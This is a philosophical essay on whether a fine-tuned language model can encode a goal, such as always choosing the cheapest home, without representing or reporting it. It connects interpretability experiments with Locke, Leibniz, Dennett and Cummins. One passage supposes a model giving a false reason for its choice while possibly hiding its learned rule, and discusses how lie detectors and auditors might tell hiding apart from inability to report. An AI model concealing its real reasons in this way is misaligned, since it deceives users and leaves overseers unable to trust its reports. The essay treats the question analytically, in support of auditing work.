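# Whether a trained model can hold a goal it does not represent, and what its self-reports show

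## What it can mean for a trained model to have a goal

A language model is a program that predicts text, and its behavior depends on billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand. Developers pick the examples and a way of scoring the model's output, and an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers to improve the score. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, "We specify how models learn, but not what they learn."

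When training leaves a model with a steady tendency to bring about a certain outcome or follow a certain rule, people say that the model has a goal. This can mean different things, and a test that settles one of them may not settle the others. For instance, it is unclear whether a model could have such a tendency without representing the goal internally, or without being able to think about the goal or report it.

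### Weights, activations and fine-tuning

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. They normally stay fixed once training ends, and every conversation uses the same ones. Activations are the numbers the model computes from its weights and a particular input, so they change with the input.

Most current language models are transformers, a design that cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each token position the model keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer reads the list and adds its own results to it, in two steps. If h is the stream as it enters a layer, then, leaving out some rescaling,

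h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

The attention step, Attn, carries information from one token position to another. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) step, a small network inside the layer, transforms the numbers at each position separately. After the last layer, a fixed matrix turns the stream into a score for every possible next token.

We can look for a goal in a network's weights or in its activations. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, places standing attitudes, such as a belief that a person keeps while asleep, in the weights and active attitudes in the activations.

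Fine-tuning is further training of a model that already works, usually on a much smaller set of examples. Each example pairs a prompt x with a desired answer y. The training objective, meaning the score that training raises, is the sum over all examples and all answer tokens of

log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

which is the log of the probability that the model gives to the next token of the desired answer, given the prompt and the answer so far. No goal appears in this formula. If the answers in the examples all serve some purpose, that purpose is a pattern in the data, and the model may or may not pick it up.

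Full fine-tuning changes every weight, which is expensive for large models. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced a cheaper method that many later experiments use. It freezes each original weight matrix W and learns a small correction:

W′ = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns and A has r rows and k columns, with r (the rank) far smaller than d or k. B starts at zero, so the model begins fine-tuning unchanged. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two can be enough even where d is 12,288. A square matrix of that size has about 151 million numbers, while a rank-two correction to it has 49,152. The correction is called a LoRA adapter, and it contains everything fine-tuning added to the model. But *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) notes that people cannot generally interpret such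 weight changes by inspecting them.

### The cheapest home

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several hundred models, each with a known behaviour, and used them to teach models to report what they have learned. One behaviour was always buying the cheapest home. For rules of this kind, the researchers wrote problem templates with five numerical values, reworded the templates many times and drew the values at random. They instructed a language model to follow the rule when answering the problems. A second model then rewrote the answers to remove every explicit mention of the rule, keeping the choice and the reasoning. Each rule had between 450 and 1,000 examples, and training went through them twice.

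A slightly idealised version of this model makes a useful test case. Its prompts list homes with their prices, floor areas, ages and commuting times. Every training answer picks the cheapest home, and no answer ever gives price as the reason. Someone who says that this model "has the goal of choosing the cheapest home" could be making any of four claims:

1. Training rewarded cheap choices.
2. The model now reliably makes them.
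3. Some inner state stands for "choose the cheapest", and that state drives the choice.
4. The model can reason with that content and report it.

The first is about the training objective and its data, the second about a disposition, the third about representation, and the fourth about access. In a person, these tend to occur together. A buyer who is praised for saving money and starts to save it usually knows she is doing so, and will say so if asked. In a trained network, the four need not occur together.

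### Rewarded but not learned

Training can reward a behaviour that the model fails to acquire. Shenoy and colleagues measured how often their models showed the trained behaviour on fresh prompts and found that the rate varied widely. Some models never showed the behaviour, having been trained on data in which only a small share of the examples contained it.

A model can also learn a rule close to the intended one. If every training prompt gave prices in dollars, "choose the cheapest home" and "choose the home with the smallest number after a dollar sign" would earn the same score. Only a prompt with one price in yen would distinguish them.

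When a model is trained on a numerical reward instead of example answers, the reward is no better a guide to what the model has learned. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) argues that a reward of 7 means nothing by itself. Its meaning comes from how the whole reward function ranks ways of behaving, and two functions with different numbers can produce the same ranking. The paper also restates a theorem that in any finite environment of the standard kind, there is some way of sorting strategies into good and bad that no reward depending only on the latest state can capture. Designers may therefore be unable to score exactly what they want, and the model may learn something different from what they score.

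### Learned but not represented

Suppose the model picks the cheapest home every time. Whether anything in it represents that rule depends on what representation requires. Chalmers uses "representation" for an inner entity that stands for something else, as the symbol "2" stands for the number two, and he warns that finding the right concepts inside a model is not enough to find a goal. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active, the system could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even if it represents a complete proposition, it could believe or suppose that proposition rather than aim at it.

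The warning applies to the example of the homes. Any model that compares prices competently probably has states that represent the prices, and it may have one that represents "the second home is the cheapest". A model that always bought the most expensive home could have the same states. The third claim also requires a state with the content "choose the cheapest" that works as an aim.

Abel and Ho argue that, unlike habits, goals combine flexibly with knowledge about the world to guide behaviour. Psychologists test for the difference by changing the value of an outcome. For example, an experimenter moves the water that a rat has learned to run to in a maze. If the rat stops going to the old spot after minimal training, researchers take that as evidence that it represents a goal. A comparable test would be to tell the model that the home with the lowest asking price comes with a large unpaid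 tax bill, which the buyer must settle. A model that aims at the lowest cost should switch to another home, while one with a habit of picking the lowest listed figure would not. Even if the model switched, the test wouldn't show how its weights produced the switch.

A model could pass many such tests without the extra state. Its weights might compare the prices so that the lowest one always has the strongest effect on the answer. "Choose the cheapest" would then correctly describe what the comparison does, even though no activation would carry that content. Barez and colleagues mention a more general view, that some of the features researchers look for emerge from the dynamics of the underlying computation rather than being explicitly represented.

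Dispositionalists would reply that the missing state doesn't matter, because to desire something is just to have a suitable set of dispositions across actual and possible circumstances. *AI Wellbeing* (2025), which applies theories of belief and desire to AI agents built on language models, reports that one version of this view is popular enough for an opponent to call it the "standard theory" of desire. On the dispositionalist view, a model that chose the cheaper option across a wide enough range of situations would want the cheapest home, whatever its activations looked like. Representationalists require more internal structure than dispositionalists do.

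This is largely a disagreement about which fact should be called a "goal". A dispositionalist who grants that the model has a goal can still ask whether any inner state represents it, and would still have to examine the model to find out. It therefore seems best to use "learned goal" in the thin sense, for an outcome or rule that the model's behaviour reliably serves, and to call the goal *encoded* when the weights produce that behaviour. Neither term implies anything about whether the model represents the goal.

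### Represented but not accessible

People have access to only part of what their brains do. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives the usual signs of access: people can describe the processing, control it and use it for deliberate reasoning. They cannot do this with the processing that adjusts their posture. The paper it summarizes, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, presents evidence for a similar division in Anthropic's Claude models.

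One of its experiments gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the same passage twice, each time after a different question. The researchers read the activations with a technique that lists the words an internal state disposes the model to say, now or later. Asked which word came next, the model answered "unacceptable", an adjective, but the word "adjective" never appeared in the readout. Asked what part of speech would come next, the model answered "adjective", and the word appeared in the readout at three positions in the passage. The researchers conclude that the model represented and used the next word's part of speech both times, and that the question affected only whether its label became available for report.

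This is only suggestive as a case of the third claim holding without the fourth. The evidence that the model represented the property in the first run is its choice of a fitting word, but that is evidence of a disposition. The model could also name the property as soon as someone asked, so the content was accessible but unused. A second experiment comes closer to such a case. The researchers split the model's internal vectors for various concepts into a part that their technique picks out as verbalizable and a remainder. The verbalizable part made up only 6–7% of the variance. When they swapped that part for the matching part of another concept, the new concept entered the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. When they swapped the remainder, it did so in 5%. Most of what the activations carried about a concept therefore had little influence on what the model reported. However,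 the experiment used concepts such as sports and countries, and whether goals behave the same way remains an open question.

Shenoy and colleagues studied a model that had learned to attach a caution label to each sentence, listing hazards and protective gear. They decoded its residual stream while it answered a question about itself. Words related to the habit ranked high in some layers but faded before the last ones, and the model did not mention the habit. They chose this single behaviour as representative. Chalmers's warning applies here too, since a model can have an active concept of protective gear without having the aim of writing about it.

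### What would tell the claims apart

This leaves two questions about the model. Can it reliably choose the cheapest home even if no inner state represents that rule? And if some state does represent the rule, could the model still be unable to reason with it or report it?

Each claim needs a different kind of evidence. The training data and the scoring method settle the first, and new choices under varied conditions bear on the second. Barez and colleagues' definition of a feature gives a workable standard for the third. A feature's activation should predict that a concept is present, and changing that activation should change the behaviour that goes with the concept. In the homes example, researchers would need to find a state that tracks the rule, then show that removing it, or replacing it with "choose the largest", changes which home the model picks. In *A Behavioural and Representational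 Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) kept these kinds of evidence separate when they studied a model moving through a grid towards a target. They compared its moves with the best possible ones, and decoded from its activations a rough map that included the target's location.

The experiment closest to the home example measured the second and fourth claims but not the third. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) invented 100 characters, each facing one kind of purchase, such as condos or refrigerators. Each character had a random weight between −100 and +100 for each of five attributes and chose the option with the higher weighted total. Always buying the cheapest home is the special case with a negative weight on price and zero on everything else. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 50 choices per character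 without showing it the weights. They then used new choices to estimate the weights the model was using, which correlated at 0.84 with the intended ones. When asked in a separate conversation how heavily it weighed each attribute, the model gave figures that correlated at 0.54 with the weights it used. The correlation was 0.10 for the model before fine-tuning.

The disposition came through training largely intact, and the model could report a good part of it. This counts against any general claim that models cannot report the rules they learn. But the researchers did not examine the model's internals, and they say they are agnostic about whether it introspected. They also raise the possibility that, in an earlier study of risk-seeking models, training instilled both a tendency and a habit of describing oneself as having it. The same may be true of their own study, in which case the model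 could describe itself correctly without introspecting.

### Why the difference matters

A buyer asks the cheapest-home model why it recommended a particular flat, and it answers that the commute is short. That is not why it chose the flat. If the model has access to its rule, it is hiding the rule. If the rule is encoded but the model can't access it, the model may be giving the best answer it can, and an honest model could give the same one.

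Developers need to treat the two cases differently. Training a model to be truthful can change what it is willing to say, but does not enable it to report a rule it cannot access. A lie detector that compares what the model takes to be true with what it says would find no conflict over such a rule. Auditors who question models have to consider both cases. Shenoy and colleagues found that three models of different sizes, asked about their trained behaviours without help, described them correctly less than 10% of the time. That figure alone does not show whether the models never learned the behaviours, learned them without representing them internally, represented them but could not report them, or could report them but didn't.

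## Locke's dilemma about unperceived impressions, and Leibniz's reply

In the seventeenth century, a dispute over innate knowledge led philosophers to argue about whether a mind can contain something it has never noticed. Many philosophers and churchmen held that God or nature had stamped certain principles on every human mind at the start of its existence, often citing "whatever is, is" and "nothing can both be and not be". John Locke attacked this doctrine in Book I of *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, which went on sale in December 1689. Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz answered him in *New Essays on Human Understanding*, a dialogue he finished in 1704 but which was not published until 1765.

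Locke's main argument is that the doctrine of innate principles is either false or empty, depending on what "imprinted" means. Anyone who says that training has left a goal in a model's weights, where the model cannot report it, faces a similar dilemma.

### The argument in steps

Defenders of innate principles pointed out that everyone accepts them. Locke replies that universal agreement would prove nothing if people could have reached it in some other way. He adds that there is no such agreement, because young children and many adults have never thought of these principles. A defender can still say that the principles are in those people's minds unnoticed. Section 5 of Locke's second chapter tries to close off that answer:

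1. If a principle is imprinted on a mind, that mind perceives it.
2. The supposed innate principles are self-evident, so a mind that perceives them assents to them.
3. Young children have minds, but they neither perceive these principles nor assent to them.
4. So the principles are not imprinted on children's minds, and they are not innate.
5. Suppose a defender gives up step 1 and says that "imprinted" means only that the mind is able to come to know the principle.
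6. A mind is able to come to know every truth it will ever learn, and many that it never will.
7. So all those truths are imprinted too, and calling a few principles innate no longer sets them apart from anything.

(Editions number the chapters differently. Fraser's 1894 edition leaves Locke's introduction unnumbered, which turns chapter ii into chapter i, and Leibniz counts in the same way. The section numbers stay the same.)

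Locke supports step 1 with little more than a definition of "imprinting". He says that imprinting is "nothing else but the making certain truths to be perceived", and that it is "near a contradiction" to say a truth is imprinted on the soul if the soul does not perceive it. Someone who already thinks minds contain unnoticed things can reject step 1.

Several of Locke's opponents did reject it. Rickless (2007), in *The Cambridge Companion to Locke's Essay*, distinguishes "occurrent" nativists, who think innate principles are actually present to the mind, from "dispositional" nativists, who think the mind is born with a tendency to form them. Descartes was a dispositional nativist. He compared innate ideas to gout in certain families, whose babies are born with a tendency to contract the disease but do not yet suffer from it. The Cambridge philosopher Henry More compared the mind to someone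 who hears the first two or three words of a song and recalls the rest.

In steps 5 to 7, Locke answers people like these. He thinks they have changed the subject: "The capacity, they say, is innate; the knowledge acquired." Nobody ever denied that people are born able to learn, so there would be nothing to dispute. In section 22 he makes the same complaint about "implicit" knowledge. He cannot see what it would mean for a principle to be in the mind implicitly, except that the mind can understand it and firmly assent to it. In that case every mathematical proof is innate as well, and he doubts that many mathematicians will believe their diagrams are copies of something nature engraved on their minds.

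### The "use of reason" defence

Some defenders said that people assent to innate principles when they come to the use of reason. Locke finds two claims in this.

If the defender means that people discover the principles by reasoning, then the theorems of geometry would be just as innate as the axioms, because people discover those by reasoning too. Locke also understands reason as deriving unknown truths from known ones. If a person needs reason to find a truth that was in the mind all along, the person both knew it and did not know it.

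Or the defender may mean that people notice the principles at the age when they begin to reason. Locke says this is false, since children reason about many things long before they think of the maxim about being and not being. He adds that even if it were true, it would not prove that the maxims are innate. One could just as well argue that they are innate because people first assent to them when they learn to speak.

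A later version of the defence is that everyone assents to the principles on first hearing and understanding them. Locke replies that everyone also assents at once to "White is not black" and a million similar propositions, whose ideas plainly come from the senses. *Locke on Innate Ideas*, a 2025 course page from Pomona College, argues that these defences share a weakness, because the conditions under which they say a person would assent may be the same ones in which the person acquires the idea.

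### What Locke allows memory to hold

Step 1 is too strong, because people know many things they are not thinking about. Locke addresses this in Book I, chapter iv, section 20, which he added in the second edition. He says an idea is in the mind if the mind is perceiving it now, or if the mind once perceived it and memory can bring it back. When memory brings it back, the person is conscious of having had it before. Whatever meets neither condition "is in the mind no way at all".

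Locke's example is a blind man he had once talked with, who lost his sight to smallpox as a child and had no more notion of colours than someone born blind. Locke concludes that this man had no ideas of colours in his mind, although he had once seen them. If a surgeon restored such a person's sight, the colours would seem entirely new to him. But he could then call them to mind in the dark, and Locke is willing to say that they would be in his mind even when he was not thinking of them.

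Rickless points out that this changes step 1 of the argument, which must now be that if a principle is in a mind, the mind perceives it or has perceived it before. Locke can still reach his conclusion if there are people who have never perceived the principles. He challenges his opponents to produce anyone who, on first thinking of an innate idea, remembered it as already familiar. But Rickless notes that Locke kept using the stronger premise elsewhere, for instance when he said that someone who needed reason to discover an imprinted truth would both know it and not know it.

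This concession weakens Locke's position more than he admits. If an idea can be in the mind while nobody perceives it, then unperceived content is not contradictory, and memory differs from innate knowledge only in its history. Suppose two people would both answer "56" when asked for seven times eight. One learned it at school, and the other was born with exactly the brain state that schooling produced in the first. Locke can fairly say that only the first person remembers the answer, but it is harder to see why a past event should decide whether the second person's present state contains it. Leibniz makes this point when he asks why nature couldn't hide unacquired knowledge in the soul if memory can hide acquired knowledge there.

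### The veins in the marble

Leibniz's best-known reply uses two blocks of marble. A sculptor can carve a Hercules from either. One block is uniform, and nothing in it favours Hercules over any other figure. The other has veins that already mark out his shape, so it is more inclined to become a Hercules, although the sculptor still has to do a lot of work to expose and polish the veins. Leibniz says innate truths are in us the way Hercules is in the veined block. They are inclinations or dispositions, and we can have them without thinking of them.

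The comparison answers steps 5 to 7. Locke had offered two options, that the mind perceives a truth or that it is merely able to learn it, and Leibniz says there is something in between. In Jonathan Bennett's modernised version of the text, Leibniz contrasts a "bare faculty" with "a disposition, an aptitude, a preformation" that makes the truth derivable from the soul itself. Wax can take any shape, so its ability to take one shape doesn't distinguish it from other wax, whereas the veins are particular to one block of marble.

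Leibniz then accepts part of the consequence that Locke had presented as absurd. He says that every truth of arithmetic and geometry is innate, including the difficult theorems, but that it doesn't follow that every truth is innate. The senses supply only instances, and no number of instances can show that something must be so. The Greeks and Romans always saw night follow day within twenty-four hours, but they would have been wrong to expect the same near the North Pole. Leibniz concludes that the mind must draw necessary truths from its own resources, while truths of fact depend on the senses. "The sweet is not the bitter" is a mixed case, in which the mind applies an innate axiom to ideas that came from tasting things.

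So "innate" still marks a distinction for Leibniz, but not where Locke expected. Rickless thinks Locke's argument is weak here because Locke assumed that all his opponents would deny that theorems are innate, and the dispositional nativists had no reason to deny it.

Leibniz also explains what innate principles do before anyone notices them. People often argue from premises they neither state nor think of, and the argument's force still depends partly on those premises. He thinks people use the principle of contradiction in this way all the time. Anyone, however uneducated, is upset when a liar contradicts himself about something that matters to them. He says general principles are as necessary to thinking as muscles and tendons are to walking, and a person can walk without knowing anything about tendons.

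Locke had described similar behaviour and explained it differently. A small child knows that its nurse is not the cat it plays with, and that the mustard it refuses is not the apple it cries for. Locke thinks the child knows these particular things without relying on the principle that a thing cannot both be and not be. He and Leibniz agree about what children and adults can do, but disagree about whether one general principle or many separate pieces of knowledge explains it. Neither had any means of looking inside the mind to find out.

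### Minute perceptions

Leibniz also challenges step 1, because he thinks minds perceive far more than they are aware of. To hear the roar of the sea, we must in some way hear each wave, although nobody could pick out a single one. People who live beside a mill stop noticing its motion, but it still affects them. A loud noise would not wake a sleeper who did not perceive its quiet beginning. He says these tiny perceptions often determine what we do, such as whether we turn left or right, when we think nothing inclined us either way.

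Leibniz argues that each wave must have some effect on a person who hears the sea, because a hundred thousand nothings cannot make something. That seems right, but an effect on the listener is not yet a perception. A smoke alarm that sounds at a certain density of smoke depends on a great many particles, yet it does not detect any single one. Another of Leibniz's examples is more convincing. Sometimes we fail to notice a noise until someone draws our attention to it a moment later, and then we remember having heard it. This gives us some reason to think that we perceived the noise itself before we became aware of it.

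The veins in marble are a structure that makes a certain result likely, whereas a minute perception is an actual perception that its owner has not noticed. Leibniz believes in both, and he says that actual thoughts, often ones we cannot detect, always accompany our innate dispositions and correspond to them. He therefore denies that the mind must be aware of the content that matches a disposition, but he does not support the view that a disposition can exist with no such content anywhere in the mind.

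### What makes a disposition specific enough

Leibniz shows that there could be a state between perceiving a truth and merely being able to learn it, but it is less clear what it takes for a mind to be in that state.

Ready assent can't be the test of whether a truth is innate. Leibniz himself says that some innate truths take great effort to find, and Locke had shown that people assent just as readily to truths about colours and tastes.

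The marble example suggests a better standard: the disposition should favour one result over others under the same treatment. If a sculptor gave both blocks the same blows, the veined one would be more likely to end up as Hercules. This standard excludes bare capacities, but it also admits Descartes's example of gout. A baby from a gouty family is more likely to develop the disease than another baby who goes on to live in the same way. The tendency is specific and has a cause inside the body, but nobody would say that the baby knows anything about gout. A disposition may therefore have no content, however specific it is.

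Leibniz's criterion is that the mind can prove the truth from its own resources. This may work for geometry, but it doesn't help with inclinations or rules of conduct that nobody has ever tried to prove.

Leibniz's comparison with unstated premises is the most promising of the four. By this standard, a principle belongs to a mind if the mind's reasoning depends on it across many subjects. A tendency to gout does not meet the standard, since no one reasons from it. The principle would also explain how the person already thinks, whereas from a bare capacity we learn only what the person could be brought to accept. But Leibniz does not say how to establish that a person's reasoning depends on one general principle. As Locke's example of the child shows, the same behaviour might come from many particular pieces of knowledge.

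Leibniz therefore answers the charge that his claim is empty, but he has not shown that human minds have the innate dispositions he describes. Rickless similarly concludes that Locke, in Book I, defeats the view that innate principles are actually present to the mind and leaves dispositional nativists with the burden of proof.

### Inclinations without known truths

Locke and Leibniz also argued about "practical" principles, meaning principles of conduct. This part of their debate is closer to the question about trained models, because a goal is something a person pursues rather than a truth they accept, as the maxims about being and not being are.

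In Leibniz's dialogue, Philalethes, who speaks for Locke, concedes that nature has given everyone a desire for happiness and an aversion to misery, and that these constantly influence all our actions. He even calls them innate practical principles, but he denies that they are impressions of a truth on the understanding. Locke therefore accepts that a built-in tendency can steer behaviour, but objects to treating that tendency as knowledge.

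Leibniz answers that an inclination becomes a practical truth when the understanding expresses it, and that the understanding expresses everything in the soul, though not always in distinct thoughts. It follows that every innate inclination comes with an innate truth. The argument depends on the claim that the understanding expresses everything in the soul, which is part of Leibniz's wider theory of the soul. Without that claim, one would need separate evidence to get from "this creature is inclined towards happiness" to "something in this creature represents happiness as its aim".

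Locke also treats conduct as evidence of what people believe, since he thinks "the actions of men the best interpreters of their thoughts". Robbers keep faith with one another and then plunder the next honest man they meet. He infers that they follow justice inside the gang as a rule of convenience, to keep the gang together, and not as a principle. Someone who watched them only among themselves could mistakenly conclude that they held justice as a principle. Leibniz objects that people often act against what they know, as when they eat what they know will make them ill, so a lapse in conduct does not prove that they lack the knowledge.

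### The dilemma applied to a learned goal

The cheapest-home model, which follows its rule without ever mentioning it, is an analogous case. Suppose someone says the goal of choosing the cheapest home is "in the weights".

If saying that the goal is in the weights means that the model can reason with the goal and report it, the model's answers count against the claim. If it means only that the model can choose the cheapest home, the claim is true but uninteresting, because a competent model could do that before the fine-tuning if the user asked for it. Other training examples could have taught the model to pick the largest home or the oldest, so in this weak sense those goals are in the weights too.

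The objection to "would assent under certain conditions" also applies to models. If a model pursues a goal only after a prompt describes it, the goal may have come from the prompt.

Leibniz's marble suggests a test. Researchers can give the same listings to the model before and after fine-tuning, with no instruction about price. If only the fine-tuned model keeps choosing the cheapest home, then training has disposed it toward that goal, as the veins dispose the marble toward the shape of Hercules. Leibniz had no human mind without such veins to use for comparison, so the modern question is easier than his in this respect. The result would justify calling the goal encoded but not represented, just as a family tendency to gout does not show that a baby has an idea of gout.

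The analogy fails in some important ways. Locke and Leibniz were arguing about where ideas come from, and nobody doubts that this model's rule came from its training. Locke argued that knowledge comes from experience, and a fine-tuned rule is more like something learned that way than something innate, so his points about universal agreement don't apply to it.

Locke also assumes that a mind perceives everything in it or, in the case of memory, once perceived it. Nothing in the design of a transformer supports this assumption. Even the weaker version for memory may fail, because the training answers never stated the rule, and the model may have learned the behaviour without ever representing the rule. Locke would then have to say that the rule is not in the model at all, which seems a poor description of something that determines which home the model recommends.

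The analogy is weakest on imprinting itself. Locke says that an impression the mind never notices is no impression. But fine-tuning changes the weights whether or not the model can report the change, and anyone with both versions can subtract one from the other. We don't know what the difference does. It might implement one general rule about price, or a collection of separate adjustments for different kinds of listing, like the child's knowledge that the nurse is not the cat.

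Without the assumption of transparency, step 1 gives no reason to deny that a trained model has a goal, and the model's failure to report the goal does not prove that it is absent. The charge of emptiness does not depend on transparency, so it still needs an answer. Anyone who says that a goal is in the weights must mean something that was not already true of the model before training. To say that the model also knows or follows a rule, they need more than a specific tendency with an internal cause, because gout fits that description too. The philosopher Martin Davies offers one candidate for this middle state, a single inner cause behind all the behaviour that a rule describes. Robert Cummins offers another, arguing that a system can execute a rule that it does not represent anywhere.

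## How a system can follow a rule it does not represent

Cummins took his main example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's 1977 review of Fodor's *The Language of Thought*, which Dennett reprinted in *Brainstorms* (1978). Dennett recalled a chess program's designer complaining about a rival program: "It thinks it should get its queen out early." This description was useful to the rival program's opponents, who could usually count on chasing its queen around the board. The program contained explicit representations at many levels, but none of them meant anything like "I should get my queen out early". The tendency came from how its processes interacted.

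### Why Dennett accepts the designer's remark

The philosopher Jerry Fodor, who wrote the book under review, held that to believe something is to stand in a computational relation to a sentence in an inner language. If Fodor is right, the designer's remark is false or at best a figure of speech, because the program contains no such sentence.

Dennett thinks people believe far more than they could have put into inner sentences. His readers had presumably believed for years that wild zebras don't wear overcoats, but he guessed that none of them had thought of it until he mentioned it. It is also implausible that they had worked it out unconsciously as children.

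Dennett also imagines a robot, Ruth, whose internal processes match those of a woman called Mary as closely as you like. If Mary believes something, so does Ruth. Engineers then give a second robot, Sally, a program that is equivalent to Ruth's but computes differently. Sally's delays and mistakes may not match Mary's. But if we attribute Mary's beliefs and desires to Sally, we can predict Sally's actions as well as Ruth's, so Dennett concludes that Sally has the beliefs too.

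Dennett thinks internal structure matters. He says that we could not think if our brains were "as homogeneous as jelly", and he allows that cognition may turn out to require inner representations. But he rejects Fodor's inference that a system that believes something must contain a sentence expressing that belief.

The zebra example gives the chess case less support than it seems to. People can derive the fact about zebras from other things they know, and it makes no difference to what they do until someone asks, but the tendency to bring out the queen affects game after game. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* reports Fodor's point that the program's belief is not merely potential, because the program operates on it. The story of Sally is closer to the chess case, but it shows only that the attribution predicts behaviour. We still don't know what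 in the program makes the prediction come true, or when it would fail.

### A goal built during play

In *Inexplicit Information*, Cummins (1986) agrees with Dennett that such attributions are common and useful. He objects to making them without asking how they relate to what the system does represent. To find out, he imagines several ways of building a program called CHESS that gets its queen out early.

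Cummins first sets aside a case in which a program can represent early queen moves while it runs, even though its text doesn't mention them. Suppose CHESS has a rule to construct the goal of deploying its highest-rated available piece whenever a certain situation arises. If that situation usually arises early in the game, when the queen is the highest-rated available piece, CHESS will usually construct the goal "deploy the queen" then. Cummins suspects that Dennett's real program worked like this. He calls the case "boring" because CHESS then has an ordinary, explicit goal.

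A trained model's weights are roughly comparable to the text of a program, and its activations to what the program constructs while it runs. Someone could search the weights for a goal about price and find none, because the model constructs that goal in its activations each time it reads a list of homes.

### Information in the order of the steps

For the rest of his paper, Cummins assumes that CHESS never constructs a representation of the queen goal. He then looks for other places where the information could be.

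The order of a program's steps can carry information that the program does not represent. Cummins describes a repair system that checks a circuit's capacitors only after it has verified the power supply. If the system has reached the capacitor check, the power supply must be fine, so nothing in its memory needs to record this. Cummins calls such information control-implicit and says that programmers rely on it constantly.

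CHESS might consider its pieces in order of value, starting with the lowest, and turn to a more valuable piece only when it finds no acceptable move with a lesser one. Suppose the designer wrote the move scoring for the later stages of the game and gave high marks for aggression. Few opening moves are aggressive, so CHESS keeps rejecting moves by the lesser pieces and gets to the queen much too early. It then acts on the assumption that only a queen move will do, without ever representing bringing the queen out early as a goal. An engineer who looked only at the order of the pieces would have expected CHESS to keep the queen at home in the opening.

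### Information in the surroundings

Directions to a house can lead someone there without stating where the house is. Cummins imagines directions that say only when to turn left or right and how many intersections and houses to count. A reader given one set of directions to his house and another to his friend Paul's could not tell whether the two men live in the same place without following both sets, on the streets or on a detailed map. Cummins calls the information about where the house is domain-implicit, because it is as much in the geography as in the directions.

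CHESS could have poor tactics for controlling the centre of the board. Good opponents would tend to respond to them in similar ways, which might leave CHESS unable to protect its knights except by bringing out the queen. Cummins thinks it would then be misleading to say that CHESS thinks it should deploy the queen early. If anyone has that goal, it is the opponent. He still counts the early queen moves as a flaw in the program, just as directions that lead to the bus depot are bad directions.

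The flaw appears only against certain opponents. Cummins compares this to directions that use parked cars as landmarks. The directions usually work, because the neighbours are home by evening and park in front of their houses, but sometimes the directions lead to the deli.

### Executing a rule without knowing it

Suppose instead that the programmer wrote the rule "if it is early in the game, deploy the queen" into the program. Even then, Cummins denies that CHESS thinks it should get its queen out early, though this seems the best case for saying that it does.

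CHESS represents where the pieces are and that the game has only just begun, because other instructions make it record those facts. No instruction makes it record the rule about the queen. It carries out that rule without representing it, in the same way that Cummins says a rubber band carries out the rule "if pulled then stretch".

He says a representation counts as a belief or a piece of knowledge only if the system can use it as a premise in reasoning and assess it against evidence. A player who believed she should bring her queen out early could infer that she would soon need to defend it, and might give up the idea after ten quick defeats. CHESS cannot do either of these things with its rule, and would still bring its queen out early after ten defeats.

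Cummins argues that CHESS does not represent the rule even though the program is stored on the computer's disk. The file is data for the interpreter, the software that reads and runs the program, and CHESS itself has no access to the file. If engineers built the same program directly into circuits, there would be no file, and CHESS would play as before.

Cummins concludes that executing a rule is not knowing or believing it. He adds that the rule shows what the programmer believed. This does not hold for trained models in general, because a model may have acquired a rule that nobody intended.

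The requirement about evidence suits beliefs better than goals. Evidence can show that early queen moves lose games, but it may have nothing to correct if a player simply likes having her queen out. Chandler (2000) argues in *On Being Inexplicit* that the designer's remark is better understood as describing a tacit desire. Roughly, he says a system tacitly desires an outcome if its behaviour has the function of bringing that outcome about and no inner state has the function of triggering that behaviour. On this view, a fungus that strangles roundworms wants to kill and eat them, but planets following Kepler's laws don't want anything because their motion has no function.

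Chandler's account does not fit the chess program as well as he thinks. He assumes that the designer built CHESS to bring its queen out early, but in Cummins's story about the order of pieces, this was an unwanted side effect. The account fits the cheapest-home model better, because training adjusted the model's weights in ways selected for making cheap choices more likely. Someone who accepts Chandler's account could therefore say that the model tacitly wants the cheapest home.

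Cummins's first condition still makes sense for a goal. We can ask whether the model can reason with the goal, for instance by working out what achieving it would require or by weighing it against something else.

### Whether procedural knowledge is knowledge

Many people would reply that CHESS does know its rule, the way a cyclist knows how to ride. Psychologists distinguish declarative memory from non-declarative abilities. *A Cognitive Perspective on Knowledge How* quotes a definition in which declarative memory covers what a person can bring to mind as a proposition or an image, and non-declarative abilities include motor, perceptual and cognitive skills. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* notes that the distinction between procedural and declarative knowledge overlaps with the philosophers' distinction between knowing how and knowing that.

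Cummins thinks it matters whether a program is given its knowledge as procedures or as statements. AI researchers had debated the choice and decided it was a matter of convenience. When a toaster won't start, a novice remembers that appliances don't start if they are unplugged and infers that she should check the plug, while an expert just checks it. The novice is slower, but she can also use her belief to infer that a toaster that has just started must be plugged in, or that unplugging it will stop a child from switching it on. The expert's rule only covers what to do when an appliance fails to start.

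Cummins allows for some procedural knowledge. A system that has the expert's rule stored in its memory, and can consult it, knows what to do. He denies only that a system knows the rules that make up its own program.

The best argument against him comes from Gilbert Ryle. People can consult a rule well or badly, so if acting intelligently always required consulting a rule first, consulting that rule would require another, and so on without end. At some point, people must be able to act intelligently without consulting anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* reports that Ryle called knowing how logically prior to knowing that. If he is right, it seems odd not to call these abilities "knowledge" when all other knowledge depends on them.

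Cummins agrees that storing a rule in memory does not get it executed. But he points out that nobody thinks rubber bands know how to stretch, so executing a rule can't be enough for knowing how. That seems right, but it doesn't settle whether CHESS has know-how, because CHESS applies its rule to a position it represents. According to Chandler, Fred Dretske proposed that a system can have tacit beliefs only about things it already represents. With a restriction of this kind, one can credit CHESS with knowing how without crediting rubber bands too.

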